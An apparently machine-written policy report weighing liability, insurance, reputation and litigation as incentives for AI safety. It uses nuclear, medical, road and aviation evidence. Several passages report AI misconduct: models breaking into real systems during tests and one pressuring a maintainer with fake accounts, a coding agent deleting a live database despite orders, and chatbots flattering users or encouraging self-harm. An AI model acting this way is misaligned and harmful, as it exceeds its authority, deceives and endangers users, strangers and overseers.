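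Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, proposes adapting the American system to AI. Developers of frontier models would be strictly liable, up to a cap, for events that caused a catastrophe or easily could have, and would have to insure against them. Trout argues that a company would pay more than it otherwise would if the cap were set well above its assets and it had to carry insurance up to the cap. He doubts that a cap far above $200 billion would make developers more careful, and thinks it would only make them reduce their activity.

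Weil rejects the model for AI. He argues that engineers know how to make a nuclear plant safe and regulators can require it, but nobody knows how to do this for highly capable AI, so developers should bear the risk of the largest losses. He thinks a cap makes sense only if liability is meant to compensate victims. He is right that the cap leaves most of the risk with the public. With a $200 billion cap, a 1-in-10,000 chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe would cost the developer $20 million on average, while the expected harm would be $1 billion. Trout's point that a higher cap would reduce activity is a weak objection, because a system whose risks exceed its benefits should not be released.

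Trout's best evidence is about monitoring. The utilities that own American reactors formed a mutual insurer, which requires its members to join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. The institute inspects plants and shares what it learns. When one utility's managers ignored its warnings, the institute went to the company's board and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and two senior executives lost their jobs. The threat of regulation helped give the institute this power, so the case does not show what insurers could do alone.

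Trout's plan would also make liability exclusive to the developer. He reasons that the developer can usually prevent such accidents most cheaply, especially as models become more autonomous. But a deployer that gave an agent unsupervised control of a power grid would owe nothing if this caused a catastrophe.

### The government as insurer

The government is usually the insurer of last resort for losses beyond what private insurers will cover. Since 2002 the US government has agreed to share insurers' losses from major terrorist attacks. Even without a formal scheme, the government is exposed to such losses, because it can hardly refuse to help disaster victims or convincingly promise never to rescue an important industry. Trout (2024) argues in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* that the government should at least charge for this protection in advance.

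The fee the government charges for indemnity matters more than the indemnity itself. The US government once charged nuclear operators a fee based on a plant's maximum power output, which gave them no reason to run the plant more carefully. Under Trout's plan, developers training models above a certain size would pay a fee for each training run, based on the expected harm from uninsurable catastrophes. The AI agent's developer would pay $1 billion under such a plan. The government could charge the fee without waiting for a near miss, finding a plaintiff or staying within a constitutional ratio.

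The risk estimates would come from a regular survey of experts, including the developers. Trout would pay respondents using a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum, which rewards answers that turn out to be more common than respondents predicted. If 30% of the experts put the risk at 1 in 1,000, but the group had expected on average that only 10% would, those who gave that answer would earn a bonus. In theory, each respondent does best by answering honestly if most of the others do too. A developer would still want to understate the risk to lower its fee, so Trout suggests fining companies that collude and ignoring each developer's answers when setting its own fee.

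The fees would help pay for safety research, which addresses the public-good problem that Weil leaves to subsidies. The government would add more to projects that several developers supported. Under the matching formula, a project's total funding is the square of the sum of the square roots of the contributions. The government would therefore add $12 million if four developers gave $1 million each, but nothing if a single developer gave $4 million.

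The survey can reward honesty, but it can't show whether the experts are right. If they all share a mistaken view, the most popular answer will be wrong, and so will the fee. The objection Weil raised on AXRP to taxing AI risk also applies here. A tax needs something to measure, and two models of the same size can pose very different risks. If the government could judge each system's risk accurately before its release, he argued, it could simply decide whether to allow the release. A fee would still have one advantage over a ban, because a developer that expected large benefits could pay it and go ahead. But the fee could not work as insurance against an existential catastrophe, since, as Trout acknowledges, a government could not pay for one either.

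## Reputation and the information it depends on

A deployer that escapes a lawsuit, or whose insurer pays the damages, can still lose customers. Lost business can therefore punish carelessness that liability does not, including carelessness that causes some harms for which tort law offers no remedy. But only people who deal with the company can impose this penalty, and only if they find out what it did.

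### When customers punish a seller

A careless company loses business if customers learn of the harm, care about it, blame the right company, and can go elsewhere. Jacob and Shapira's *An Information-Production Theory of Liability Rules* describes similar conditions. Bad news has to reach enough people, come from a source they believe, and point to a problem that is likely to happen again.

They illustrate the last condition with a 1989 study of plane crashes by Mark Mitchell and Michael Maloney. An airline's share price fell when the *Wall Street Journal* blamed a crash on something inside the airline, such as poor maintenance, but not when the newspaper blamed the weather or a mistake by airport staff. A crash gives passengers a reason to avoid an airline only if the airline was at fault.

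Customers find it harder to tell who is at fault when several companies contribute to one product. If a pharmacy's chatbot recommends twice the maximum dose of a painkiller, customers may blame the pharmacy, whose name is on the website, even if the fault lies in a model they have never heard of. The developer then suffers only if the pharmacy works out what went wrong and changes supplier.

Someone who uses a chatbot app can switch to another in a minute. Switching takes longer for a retailer that has written instructions for one model, connected it to its stock system and trained staff to use it. A job applicant rejected by an employer's software has no choice of software.

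In the running example, the test costs $1 million, and liability alone makes it worth $0.9 million to a deployer that pays damages in only 30% of cases. Suppose the deployer would also lose $40 million of future profit if its customers learned of an accident, and there is a 50% chance that they would. Since the test cuts the chance of an accident by three percentage points, reputation makes it worth 3% × 50% × $40 million, or $0.6 million. Neither liability nor reputation alone justifies the cost, but together they make the test worth $1.5 million, so the deployer runs it.

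The result changes if one of the conditions fails.

| Situation | Future profit at stake | Chance customers learn | Value of the test from reputation | Total with liability | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customers can leave freely | $40 million | 50% | $0.6 million | $1.5 million | Test |
| Half of them cannot switch | $20 million | 50% | $0.3 million | $1.2 million | Test |
| Customers rarely hear of accidents | $40 million | 5% | $0.06 million | $0.96 million | Skip |
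| Customers do not care, because strangers were hurt | None | 50% | None | $0.9 million | Skip |

Reputation has to add only $0.1 million here because liability already provides most of the incentive to test. Where liability is weak, the deployer must have far more future profit at stake before it will test. With no liability and a 50% chance of exposure, it would test only if it stood to lose about $67 million.

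Competition can strengthen or weaken the discipline that reputation imposes. Customers cannot leave a monopolist, but a company in a crowded market may earn too little from each customer to care much about losing one. Trout reviews economic models in which reputation disciplines sellers less as the number of firms rises or their products become more alike. Other models predict that sellers of similar products will compete on safety, and sometimes spend too much on it. The theory does not settle which effect is stronger for chatbots.

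### Measured penalties for fraud and pollution

Economists usually measure reputational penalties through share prices. They take the fall in a company's market value when news of misconduct breaks, adjust for market-wide movements, and subtract the fines and damages that investors expect the company to pay. They attribute the rest to reputation, meaning that investors expect customers, suppliers and lenders to offer the company worse terms.

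*The Reputational Penalty Firms Bear from Committing Criminal Fraud* (Karpoff and Lott, 1993) applied this method to 132 cases of alleged or proven fraud between 1978 and 1987. The first reports of fraud against private parties, such as customers and suppliers, cut the accused company's value by an average of 1.34%, or about $61 million. Fines and damages explained only a small part of the loss.

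The penalties for false accounts are much larger. In *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books*, Karpoff, Lee and Martin (2008) examined 585 companies that the US Securities and Exchange Commission pursued for misstating their finances between 1978 and 2002. The companies lost an average of 38% of their market value as the misconduct came out. About a quarter of that loss was value that the false accounts had added, and legal penalties, which averaged $23.5 million, explained another 9%. The remaining two-thirds was lost reputation. For every dollar by which a company had inflated its value, it lost that dollar, 36 cents in expected legal penalties, and $2.71 in reputation.

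False accounts are an extreme case, because investors who discover them must doubt everything else the company has said. The American studies also have a technical weakness, because news of an investigation, a charge, a fine and a private lawsuit can arrive over several years, and rumours may move the share price before any of it.

Armour, Mayer and Polo (2017), in *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets*, avoided this problem. British financial regulators used to announce a case only after finishing it, publishing the finding and the penalty together, and private lawsuits rarely followed. From 341 announcements between 2001 and 2011, the researchers selected 40 that concerned listed companies, had not leaked beforehand, and stated the full penalty. The companies' shares fell by an average of 1.68% over three days, while fines and compensation were only 0.26% of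 the companies' value. The reputational loss was nearly nine times the fine.

That ratio is high partly because the fines were small, and none of these studies compared the company's total loss with the harm it had done. A company could suffer a reputational penalty nine times its fine and still pay for only a fraction of the damage, so the ratio cannot show that fines and reputation together produce the right amount of care.

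### Customers and strangers

In the British cases, the share-price reaction differed greatly according to who was hurt. In 26 cases the company had wronged its own customers or investors, for example by selling them unsuitable financial products, and its shares fell by an average of 2.62%. In the other 14 it had wronged outsiders, for example by neglecting checks against money laundering or failing to report trades. Those companies' shares rose by 0.24% (statistically indistinguishable from no change), although their fines were larger on average as a share of company value. Fourteen cases are too few to rule out a small penalty, but Armour and colleagues note that earlier American research, including the 1993 study of fraud, found the same pattern.

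Pollution is a closer parallel to an AI accident that injures bystanders. Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005), in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, found that companies lost market value when the press reported that they had broken environmental law, but the loss was about as large as the legal penalties, so reputation added little. According to a summary of the same title by the asset manager Mirova, the sample was 478 violations between 1980 and 2000, with documented fines for 148. Brady, Evans and Wehrly (2019), in *Reputational penalties for environmental violations*, confirmed the result with the original data and again found no significant reputational penalty on average in more recent cases.

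Investors can disapprove of pollution and still expect a paint company that has poisoned a river to keep its customers, because those customers get the same paint as before. Customers who were sold bad paint would have a reason of their own to leave.

For general-purpose AI, reputation therefore best protects the pharmacy's customer and least protects the hospital whose computers fail after criminals use somebody's model to write malicious software. Trout notes that when an accident hurts outsiders, most of the discipline has to come from liability. But neither liability nor reputation may discipline the deployer when an AI agent defrauds a stranger, because the stranger will usually have no negligence claim and the deployer's customers may not mind, or may even have profited.

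Some customers do care how an agent treats outsiders, for moral reasons or because they worry about how it will treat them. An accountancy firm that learns its agent has deceived outsiders may reasonably fear that it will also deceive the firm. The British and environmental results suggest that this concern is usually too weak to move share prices, but customers may learn more about a product from an AI system's behaviour towards outsiders than from a factory's pollution.

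### How customers and investors have treated AI companies

Comparable measurements are difficult to make for AI. OpenAI and Anthropic grew mostly under private ownership, so they had no daily share price to study. Alphabet and Meta are publicly traded, but they earn most of their money from advertising, so the cost of a serious AI accident could be indistinguishable from ordinary movements in their share prices.

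Investors react to some AI mistakes. In February 2023 Google published an advertisement in which its Bard chatbot made a false statement about a space telescope, and Alphabet lost about $100 billion of market value in a day. The mistake injured nobody, and investors were probably worried that Google was falling behind Microsoft, which had just shown its own chatbot. The loss is therefore weak evidence of how investors would react to an accident.

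Users can force a quick repair when they can see the fault. In April 2025 OpenAI released a version of its GPT-4o model that flattered users absurdly and endorsed bad ideas. People posted examples online, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days. But customers can also reward the wrong thing. OpenAI later said that some expert testers had felt something was off before the release, but that it went ahead partly because users in a trial had seemed to like the new version.

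Trout thinks ordinary users can judge everyday reliability fairly well because reviewers and public benchmarks document it. He thinks they know less about how companies use their data or about chatbots that slowly reinforce a delusion. He expects business customers to find it especially hard to foresee what an AI system will do once they deploy it widely. An independent auditor or insurer can help by vouching for a product.

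In July 2025, an AI agent that Replit offers for writing software deleted a customer's live database after he had told it to make no changes, and he described what happened online. Replit's chief executive apologised, and within days the company began separating test databases from live ones. In September it announced that it had raised $250 million at a valuation of $3 billion. Replit may still have lost customers over the incident, but nobody can observe how fast it would have grown otherwise. The incident is a good example of reputation leading a company to fix a problem, because the victim was a customer, he knew which product had failed, and other customers could imagine the same thing happening to them.

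#### The 2026 testing incidents

In summer 2026, several developers' models harmed or endangered strangers. Between July 30 and September 9, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, the company explained that its testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt by the models to hide their actions.

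Anthropic was not the only developer to have such an incident. An OpenAI model broke into another company's database in July. CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* reported in August that Meta had confirmed an incident of its own. In September, *The Indian Express* reported in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* that Google had confirmed Gemini had entered three companies' systems.

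Anthropic disclosed both a misconfigured test and a model's tendency to ignore evidence that it is doing real damage. Customers can infer little about their own risk from the misconfigured test, because the company can correct the setting and they never depended on it. The model's tendency is more relevant to them, because they use models from the same company. By disclosing it, Anthropic gave them a reason for concern that a less candid account would have left out.

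A customer who wanted to leave over the break-ins had few places to go. Jacob and Shapira point out that buyers do not punish a seller when every other seller is accused of the same thing. There were similar incidents at Anthropic, Meta, Google and OpenAI, so a business would have had to compare the details of each or do without the leading American models. Some buyers may have taken the break-ins as proof of skill, since a model that can get into a company's systems can also help a security team find weak points in those systems.

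Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter, when it made its disclosures, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, Fortune reported in November from a securities filing. Growth over the previous quarter slowed from about 144% to about 47%, but a company whose revenue had more than doubled the quarter before would be expected to slow down anyway. The figures rule out a collapse in demand of the kind that false accounts can cause, but they do not show whether some customers left over the incidents.

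Investors have also financed a company during a scandal over harm to strangers. In January 2026 xAI announced that it had raised $20 billion while people were using its Grok chatbot to make sexualised images of real women without their consent, though its investors had probably agreed to most of the terms before the scandal grew. xAI tightened Grok's restrictions after Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked the chatbot and British regulators had opened an investigation, so government pressure explains the change at least as well as lost business does.

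#### Staff who leave

Employees know more than customers do, and a few researchers can matter a great deal to a developer. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* reports that the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had left OpenAI and called its culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary, according to *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* in Digital Market Reports.

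Such resignations inform the public and can make hiring more expensive. They are also one of the few sources of reputational pressure that can arise before anyone is hurt, and over danger to strangers as much as to customers. However, the people most likely to leave over safety are those who would have argued for more of it. On October 8 the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio urged safety-minded staff to leave the leading AI companies. If they all did, the companies would lose talent, but those who wanted to hurry would also find it easier to win internal debates about whether to release a model.

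### A reputation shared by the whole industry

An accident at one company can turn customers against its competitors too. Trout expects this to weaken the incentive to take care, because a careless company loses only part of what its accident costs the industry.

Suppose five deployers sell similar AI agents, and an accident at any one of them would make customers distrust all such agents, costing each deployer $40 million. A further precaution costs $1 million and cuts one deployer's accident risk by one percentage point, which is worth $0.4 million to that deployer and $2 million to the five together. No deployer will pay for it alone, although all five would gain if each did.

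The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979 damaged public confidence in every nuclear operator, and people in the industry began to describe the companies as "hostages of each other". The companies set up the inspection institute that later worked with their mutual insurer. Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011 strengthened opposition to nuclear power in countries far from either accident, including Germany and Switzerland.

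Developers may release dangerous systems by mistake as well as out of self-interest. Trout describes the "unilateralist's curse", in which well-meaning developers each judge for themselves whether a system is safe to release. If ten developers each have an independent 5% chance of wrongly deciding that a dangerous system is safe, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will release it. Concern for the industry's reputation does not stop a developer that sincerely believes its system is safe. Developers could reduce the danger by sharing what they know, possibly through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, but Trout thinks the forum is still far from resembling the nuclear institute.

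The owner of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant sued the reactor's manufacturer, and damaging information about both companies began to emerge in court. The two sides then settled abruptly, under pressure from other plant owners who wanted to prevent more bad publicity. Because the owners shared a reputation, they had reason to keep the public from learning how bad safety had been, as well as to improve it.

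### What lawsuits reveal

Conduct that nobody outside a company knows about cannot affect its reputation, and lawsuits are one of the main ways such conduct becomes public. In the 1990s, doctors' organisations in several countries asked governments to replace negligence with strict liability for medical accidents, even though strict liability would have made doctors easier to sue. Jacob and Shapira suggest they did so because insurers pay the damages but cannot repair a doctor's reputation, which a negligence case harms more than a strict liability case would.

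In a negligence case against a doctor, the court considers whether she caused the injury, what she knew, whether she could have avoided it, and how her practice compared with that of other doctors. Future patients want to know the same things. In the United States, they can look up doctors' disciplinary records in public databases, and hospitals can check a confidential national record of malpractice payments before hiring a doctor.

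Lawsuits help at each stage of the chain. A plaintiff can demand internal e-mails and question employees under oath. In a written opinion, a judge sorts a mass of documents into an account of who was to blame. Journalists can quote court records with little fear of a libel suit, and readers tend to trust those records. Jacob and Shapira conclude that negligence liability reduces risky activity by warning customers away from careless sellers. This partly answers Weil's complaint that negligence liability cannot limit the amount of risky activity, but only where the people at risk are customers or people whom customers care about.

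Some evidence from other industries supports them. Ramakrishnan cites research suggesting that the reputational damage from litigation deters companies more than the money they pay, and a study that found private lawsuits helped bring about car recalls.

The record for AI is more complicated. Several complaints over suicides and killings, including the Raine family's, allege that OpenAI rushed GPT-4o's safety testing, and one alleges that its partner Microsoft approved the release through a joint safety board despite knowing the testing had been rushed. Customers would need these details to judge whether a death reflected bad luck or bad management. But the *Washington Post* had already reported the compressed testing in July 2024, citing employees, more than a year before the Raine family sued. The suits brought an already public story to a much larger audience and connected it to particular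 deaths.

Copyright suits have revealed more. In a suit by authors against Meta, the court released messages in which employees discussed downloading pirated books. One engineer wrote that doing this from a company laptop did not feel right. The authors' suit against Anthropic established that the company had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies. These cases had reached discovery, when each side must hand over documents, while many of the chatbot suits have not. The copyright cases show that American courts can make AI companies hand over internal records, but they do not yet show that negligence suits will produce records about safety.

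#### Settlements and private hearings

Many cases end before the public learns much. *Garcia* was the furthest advanced of the chatbot death cases when the parties settled it in January 2026, so no witness testified at trial. Anthropic's commercial terms send disputes with business customers to arbitration, where hearings are normally private. Those customers often know more than anyone else outside the company about how its models fail.

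After an accident, the deployer in the running example expects a reputational loss of $20 million (50% of $40 million), so it would pay victims up to that much on top of their damages to keep the accident secret. If they accept $2 million, the reputational part of the test's value falls from $0.6 million to $0.06 million, and the deployer skips the test. The settlement benefits the victims but not future customers, whom nobody represents in the negotiations.

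Jacob and Shapira want judges to weigh this public loss before they seal documents or enforce secret settlements. A Florida statute already restricts court orders and agreements that conceal a public hazard. However, a grieving family may want privacy, and a company that cannot buy silence may offer a smaller settlement or litigate for longer. A rule that kept the victim's name and the payment confidential, but not evidence about the product, would protect most of what families want to keep private.

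### Why a company might avoid finding out

Ramakrishnan accepts that negligence suits expose information but worries that the threat of being sued may discourage companies from studying the harms their products cause. A developer that studies whether its chatbot worsens delusions may produce the evidence a plaintiff needs to prove causation. If it finds a danger and does not remove it completely, the study also proves that the developer knew, which can support punitive damages. Lawyers have seen this pattern in cases over toxic chemicals.

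Suppose a developer expects to pay $10 million in damages over the life of a product. An investigation would let it prevent 40% of the harm, reducing the expected damages to $6 million. But if the written findings doubled what it had to pay for each remaining injury, it would expect to pay $12 million. The developer would then be better off not investigating, even if the investigation were free. When findings double the damages per injury, an investigation saves the developer money only if it prevents more than half of the harm.

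A record of testing can also reduce damages. OpenAI has defended itself in the Raine case by pointing to its testing, and a jury may consider a company careless if it never looked for an obvious danger. If a good testing record halved the damages for each remaining injury, the same developer would expect to pay $3 million and would investigate. The incentive therefore depends on what the company expects to find. A routine test that the model will probably pass helps the company's defence. The research society most needs on new AI systems, into vague and frightening possibilities, is much riskier for the company because it may confirm a danger without showing how to fix it.

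The market creates some of this reluctance, because customers may leave a company that publishes bad news, and liability adds to it. Ramakrishnan thinks the problem is worse for AI than for drugs or chemicals, whose makers face regulators that can demand tests. Strict liability would only partly solve the problem. Evidence of carelessness would no longer affect whether a court found a company liable, but it could still increase punitive damages, and evidence that the company's model caused the injury would become even more damaging.

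Meta's experience with social media illustrates both effects. Filings made public in November 2025, in a suit by American school districts, alleged that Meta had abandoned an internal study in 2020 after finding that people who stopped using Facebook for a week felt less depressed and anxious. Meta replied that it had stopped the study because its method was flawed. If the allegation is right, the lawsuit revealed hidden research, as Jacob and Shapira would expect, and Meta had ended that research early, as Ramakrishnan would fear. The filings do not establish that Meta ended the study because it might be sued.

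#### Tests by outsiders

Independent testers could supply some of the missing information, because they do not pay damages if a model fails. But Ramakrishnan notes that many testers have the same ties to developers as potential expert witnesses do, and may still own shares in a former employer. A tester that embarrasses a developer may not get access to its next model. Academics have similar reasons to stay on good terms with the industry.

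A government tester is in a stronger position. In October 2026 the UK AI Security Institute published *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, about a test it had run in July with internet access on and the model's cyber safeguards off. During the test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute reported that no harm resulted. When it repeated the scenario and told the model that the target was a real, unrelated person, the model attacked just as often. Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". The institute published the results even though it also had reason to be embarrassed, since the test was its own.

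#### What AI companies have disclosed

The threat of lawsuits has not entirely stopped AI companies from publishing information that could be used against them. In October 2025, two months after the Raine family sued it, OpenAI estimated that in a given week about 0.15% of its 800 million weekly users, or more than a million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Plaintiffs could use the figure to argue that OpenAI knew how many users were at risk. But the disclosure also served OpenAI's defence, because the company published it alongside evidence that its newer model handled such conversations better.

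Anthropic's account of the break-ins is harder to explain as self-defence, because it described its own models as reckless. But the company faced pressures besides tort and reputation. The victims were outside the company and might have disclosed the breaches first, and since January 2026 California has required large developers to report certain serious incidents to the state. Candour also carried a risk of investigation. According to the October CBS News article *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, the US Federal Trade Commission had reportedly demanded documents about such incidents from both companies. Other developers may conclude that it is safer to disclose less.

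The public record therefore supports one of Jacob and Shapira's points, that once someone has been hurt and sues, damaging facts reach a wider audience and the company has to answer them. Its support for Ramakrishnan is only indirect, partly because a study that a company never commissions leaves no record. The two effects also apply to different dangers. A family that has lost a child will look for evidence of careless testing whether or not the company wants it found. But if a model has an unexamined ability to help someone build a weapon, there is no plaintiff until someone uses it. Until then, the company's fear of creating evidence can discourage testing, with no lawsuit to offset that effect.

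## What is known about whether liability improves safety

Nobody has measured whether liability makes AI safer. Economists have studied whether it makes hospitals, roads and small aircraft safer, mostly by comparing accidents before and after a legislature changed who could sue or how much they could win.

### Hospitals

Between 2003 and 2005, Florida, Georgia, Illinois, South Carolina and Texas capped the damages patients could win for pain, suffering and similar losses. If the threat of damages makes hospitals careful, the caps should have led to more injuries, and *The deterrent effect of tort law* (Zabinski and Black, 2022) found that they did. An earlier version of the study compared the five states with 26 that adopted no caps in those years, and estimated that reported preventable injuries rose by 10% to 15%. The increase was gradual, and deaths did not noticeably rise.

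The law professor Nora Freeman Engstrom, who reviewed that version for the online journal Jotwell in 2015, found the result somewhat surprising because only about 2% of negligently injured patients sue, insurers pay most of the damages, and a doctor's premium rarely depends on her own record. Engstrom also pointed out that the injury counts came from hospital billing records, which miss many injuries. Zabinski and Black accept that some other change in the five states might have caused the rise.

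Frakes and Jena (2016), in *Does Medical Malpractice Law Improve Health Care Quality?*, used a national survey of hospital discharges and found no decline in quality after caps on damages. They found signs of improvement when states changed what the law expected of doctors. NBER's *Medical Malpractice Laws and Health Care Quality* (2014) reports higher quality scores after some states switched from judging doctors by local customs to judging them by national standards.

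The two studies conflict on caps, but a study that finds no decline may have missed a slow one. Most other research is closer to Frakes and Jena's findings. A 2020 review of 37 studies by Michelle Mello and colleagues found little sign that doctors and hospitals facing more liability gave better care, a conclusion that *Medical errors, medical negligence and defensive medicine* also cites. In 2019 Frakes and the economist Jonathan Gruber studied American military hospitals, where active-duty soldiers cannot sue over negligent treatment but their families can. They estimated that immunity from suits cut inpatient spending by about 5%, with no measurable harm to patients.

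Lawsuits may still help hospitals learn. The Incidental Economist's *How malpractice suits might be a (small) quality-improvement tool* describes interviews in which hospital risk managers said claims had alerted them to problems, though the managers may overrate how useful claims are.

### Roads

From 1971, 16 American states adopted "no-fault" car insurance, under which an injured driver claims from her own insurer and can sue the other driver only for more serious injuries. *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities* (Cohen and Dehejia, 2003) studied all 50 states and the District of Columbia from 1970 to 1998. States that limited lawsuits also made insurance compulsory, so the researchers compared them with states that had compulsory insurance but ordinary liability. They estimated that the limits on lawsuits raised traffic deaths by about 6%.

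Earlier studies had disagreed about whether no-fault laws increased deaths. One from 1982 found that they did, and another, which repeated its method with more years of data, found the opposite. Engstrom counted nearly a dozen attempts to answer the question and considered the evidence mixed.

Cohen and Dehejia also estimated that traffic deaths rose by about 2% for each percentage point that compulsory insurance cut from the share of uninsured drivers. An increase fits the theory of moral hazard, but one this large is hard to believe. Even if the newly insured drivers had previously caused deaths at twice the average rate, they would have had to double that rate to account for the increase.

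### Aircraft, cars and other products

American makers of small aircraft spent about $24 million on liability claims in 1976 and $210 million in 1986. Fatal accidents had been falling for decades, and they fell more slowly after liability increased. *Strict Product Liability and Safety* (Nelson and Drews, 2008) argues that liability made flying more dangerous. Manufacturers raised prices, sales of new aircraft fell by 90%, and people kept flying old planes or built their own. Nelson and Drews estimate that the ageing of the fleet raised the accident rate by 25% to 35% between 1981 and 2000. But the early 1980s also brought a recession and very high interest rates, so liability may not explain the whole fall in sales.

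In 1994 Congress barred most suits against the manufacturers of small aircraft more than 18 years old. *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (Helland and Tabarrok, 2008) uses this cutoff to test how liability affects safety. A plane's design does not change when it turns 18, so any sudden change in accidents must come from the people who own and fly it. Accidents became about 13.6% less likely, according to the published estimate Tabarrok gives in Marginal Revolution's *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (2013). Owners flew the exempt planes less, especially at night, and were more likely to wear seat belts and file flight plans. The study shows how pilots respond when they cannot sue, but not whether manufacturers would design worse planes if nobody could ever sue them.

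Rubin and Shepherd (2007) studied accidental deaths of almost every kind except road deaths. They found that state laws restricting lawsuits were associated with about 24,000 fewer deaths between 1981 and 2000, and suggested that cheaper medicines and safety equipment might be the reason. This is weak evidence about how companies behave, because many of the deaths studied involved no product or possible defendant.

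### Polinsky and Shavell against Goldberg and Zipursky

Shavell's model of care supports the case for liability, but he also co-wrote one of the best-known attacks on the case for product liability. In *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability*, Polinsky and Shavell (2010) argue that companies selling popular products already have strong reasons to make them safe, because customers leave when they hear of a danger and regulators set standards. The safety benefit of lawsuits is only what they add to this, and they cost more than a dollar in legal expenses for each dollar that reaches a victim.

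Companies can lose many customers after reports that their products are dangerous. Tylenol's market share fell from 35% to 5% in 1982 after seven people died from contaminated capsules, and Audi's American sales fell by 69% after reports that its cars accelerated without warning. However, a criminal had poisoned the Tylenol, and a government study later blamed Audi's drivers. Customers punished both companies severely for dangers the companies may not have caused, so these examples show that reputation can strongly affect sales, but not that it accurately reflects how safely a company behaves.

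Polinsky and Shavell draw their evidence on safety from studies of aircraft, cars and vaccines. John Graham found no measurable effect of liability on American road deaths between 1950 and 1988. From five case studies, including one on the Ford Pinto's exploding fuel tanks, he concluded that reputation and regulators had mattered most, and that liability had sometimes hastened an improvement but had never been necessary for one. Suits against makers of the vaccine for diphtheria, whooping cough and tetanus rose from about two a year in the late 1970s to 217 a year in the mid-1980s, but the vaccine did not become safer.

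In *The Easy Case for Products Liability Law*, Goldberg and Zipursky (2010) reply that these few studies used crude measures and cannot justify abolishing a body of law. Graham, for example, measured liability by the number of reported cases in a legal database. Aircraft and vaccines are also odd products to base the argument on, since a plane has to avoid crashing to work at all. Goldberg and Zipursky point to interviews from 1983 in which executives of large firms said that product liability influenced design more than regulation or reputation did, although they could rarely tell from it what to change.

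Goldberg and Zipursky also object that Polinsky and Shavell treat customers, regulators and courts as separate forces. A lawsuit can uncover a danger that newspapers then report and regulators act on. Without the lawsuit, customers may learn of the danger too late. Firestone's defective tyres probably killed several hundred people over several years before the company recalled them. And if lawsuits and regulation do duplicate each other, a legislature could as easily abolish the regulation as the lawsuits. Apart from safety, Goldberg and Zipursky think a person wrongfully injured by a product should be able to hold its maker to account.

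Polinsky and Shavell defended their scepticism in a rejoinder, *A Skeptical Attitude About Product Liability Is Justified*. Goldberg and Zipursky are right that a failure to detect an effect in three industries does not prove there is none. But Polinsky and Shavell's argument holds even if liability improves safety slightly, because the legal costs are large and certain.

Their argument depends heavily on regulation. Suppose that, even with pressure from customers and regulators, $2 million a year of harm remains that more care could prevent, and the threat of lawsuits would prevent half of it. If the lawsuits cost $5 million a year, society spends $5 million to save $1 million. Without the regulators, $20 million a year of preventable harm might remain. Preventing half of that would save $10 million, so the same lawsuits would be worth their cost.

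The claim that tort and reputation suffice for AI assumes there is no such regulator. Aircraft need certification from the Federal Aviation Administration and vaccines need approval from the Food and Drug Administration, but chatbots do not need approval from any American agency. The studies of aircraft, cars and vaccines therefore cannot show that liability would add little to the safety of AI. They also cannot show that liability and reputation would be enough without a regulator, because a regulator contributed to safety in each of these industries.

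### *Raine v. OpenAI*

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in a San Francisco court on August 26, 2025, after their son Adam died by suicide that April. Fortune (2025) reported that, according to the complaint, Adam began using ChatGPT for schoolwork and over several months came to treat it as his "closest confidant". His parents allege that it gave him information about suicide methods, discouraged him from confiding in them and offered to help him write a suicide note. They also allege that OpenAI's systems detected how serious the conversations were but never ended them. The Center for Humane Technology, which advised the family's lawyers, reports in its *Litigation Case Study* that ChatGPT mentioned suicide six times as often as Adam did.

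The family argues that this resulted from how OpenAI designed and sold the product. They say the company knew that a chatbot that remembered past conversations, imitated empathy and flattered users would endanger vulnerable people. In their account, it released GPT-4o anyway to stay ahead of competitors, and its valuation rose from $86 billion to $300 billion. In October 2025 the family also alleged that OpenAI had twice loosened its rules on conversations about self-harm in the year before Adam died. They want damages and a court order. Carrier Management (2025) reports that the order would require OpenAI to verify users' ages, refuse to answer questions about methods of self-harm, and warn users that they could become psychologically dependent on ChatGPT.

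OpenAI denies that it was careless or that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. It also blames his "misuse" of the product, according to Lawler's *OpenAI denies liability in teen suicide lawsuit, cites 'misuse' of ChatGPT* in The Verge. OpenAI's terms required users under 18 to have a parent's consent, and forbade using ChatGPT for self-harm or bypassing its safeguards. The misuse defence looks weaker than the one on causation, because a company with hundreds of millions of users could foresee that some would be suicidal teenagers.

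### The later suits

Seven more suits followed on a single day in November 2025, four of them over suicides. Later suits allege a wider range of harms. A Californian with bipolar disorder says that ChatGPT deepened his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide, according to Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*. The parents of a Chinese woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT planned a schedule for reducing the medicine that was keeping her alive, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*.

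Benesch's *AI Reporter* (2026), a law firm's newsletter, describes two suits over a man who killed his mother and then himself. One claims that GPT-4o intensified his delusions about brain implants and assassination plots. The mother's estate has also sued Microsoft. Polinsky and Shavell think liability is more useful when a company injures strangers, who cannot take their business elsewhere, than when it injures customers. Their argument about customers, even if correct, would not rule out a claim like the mother's.

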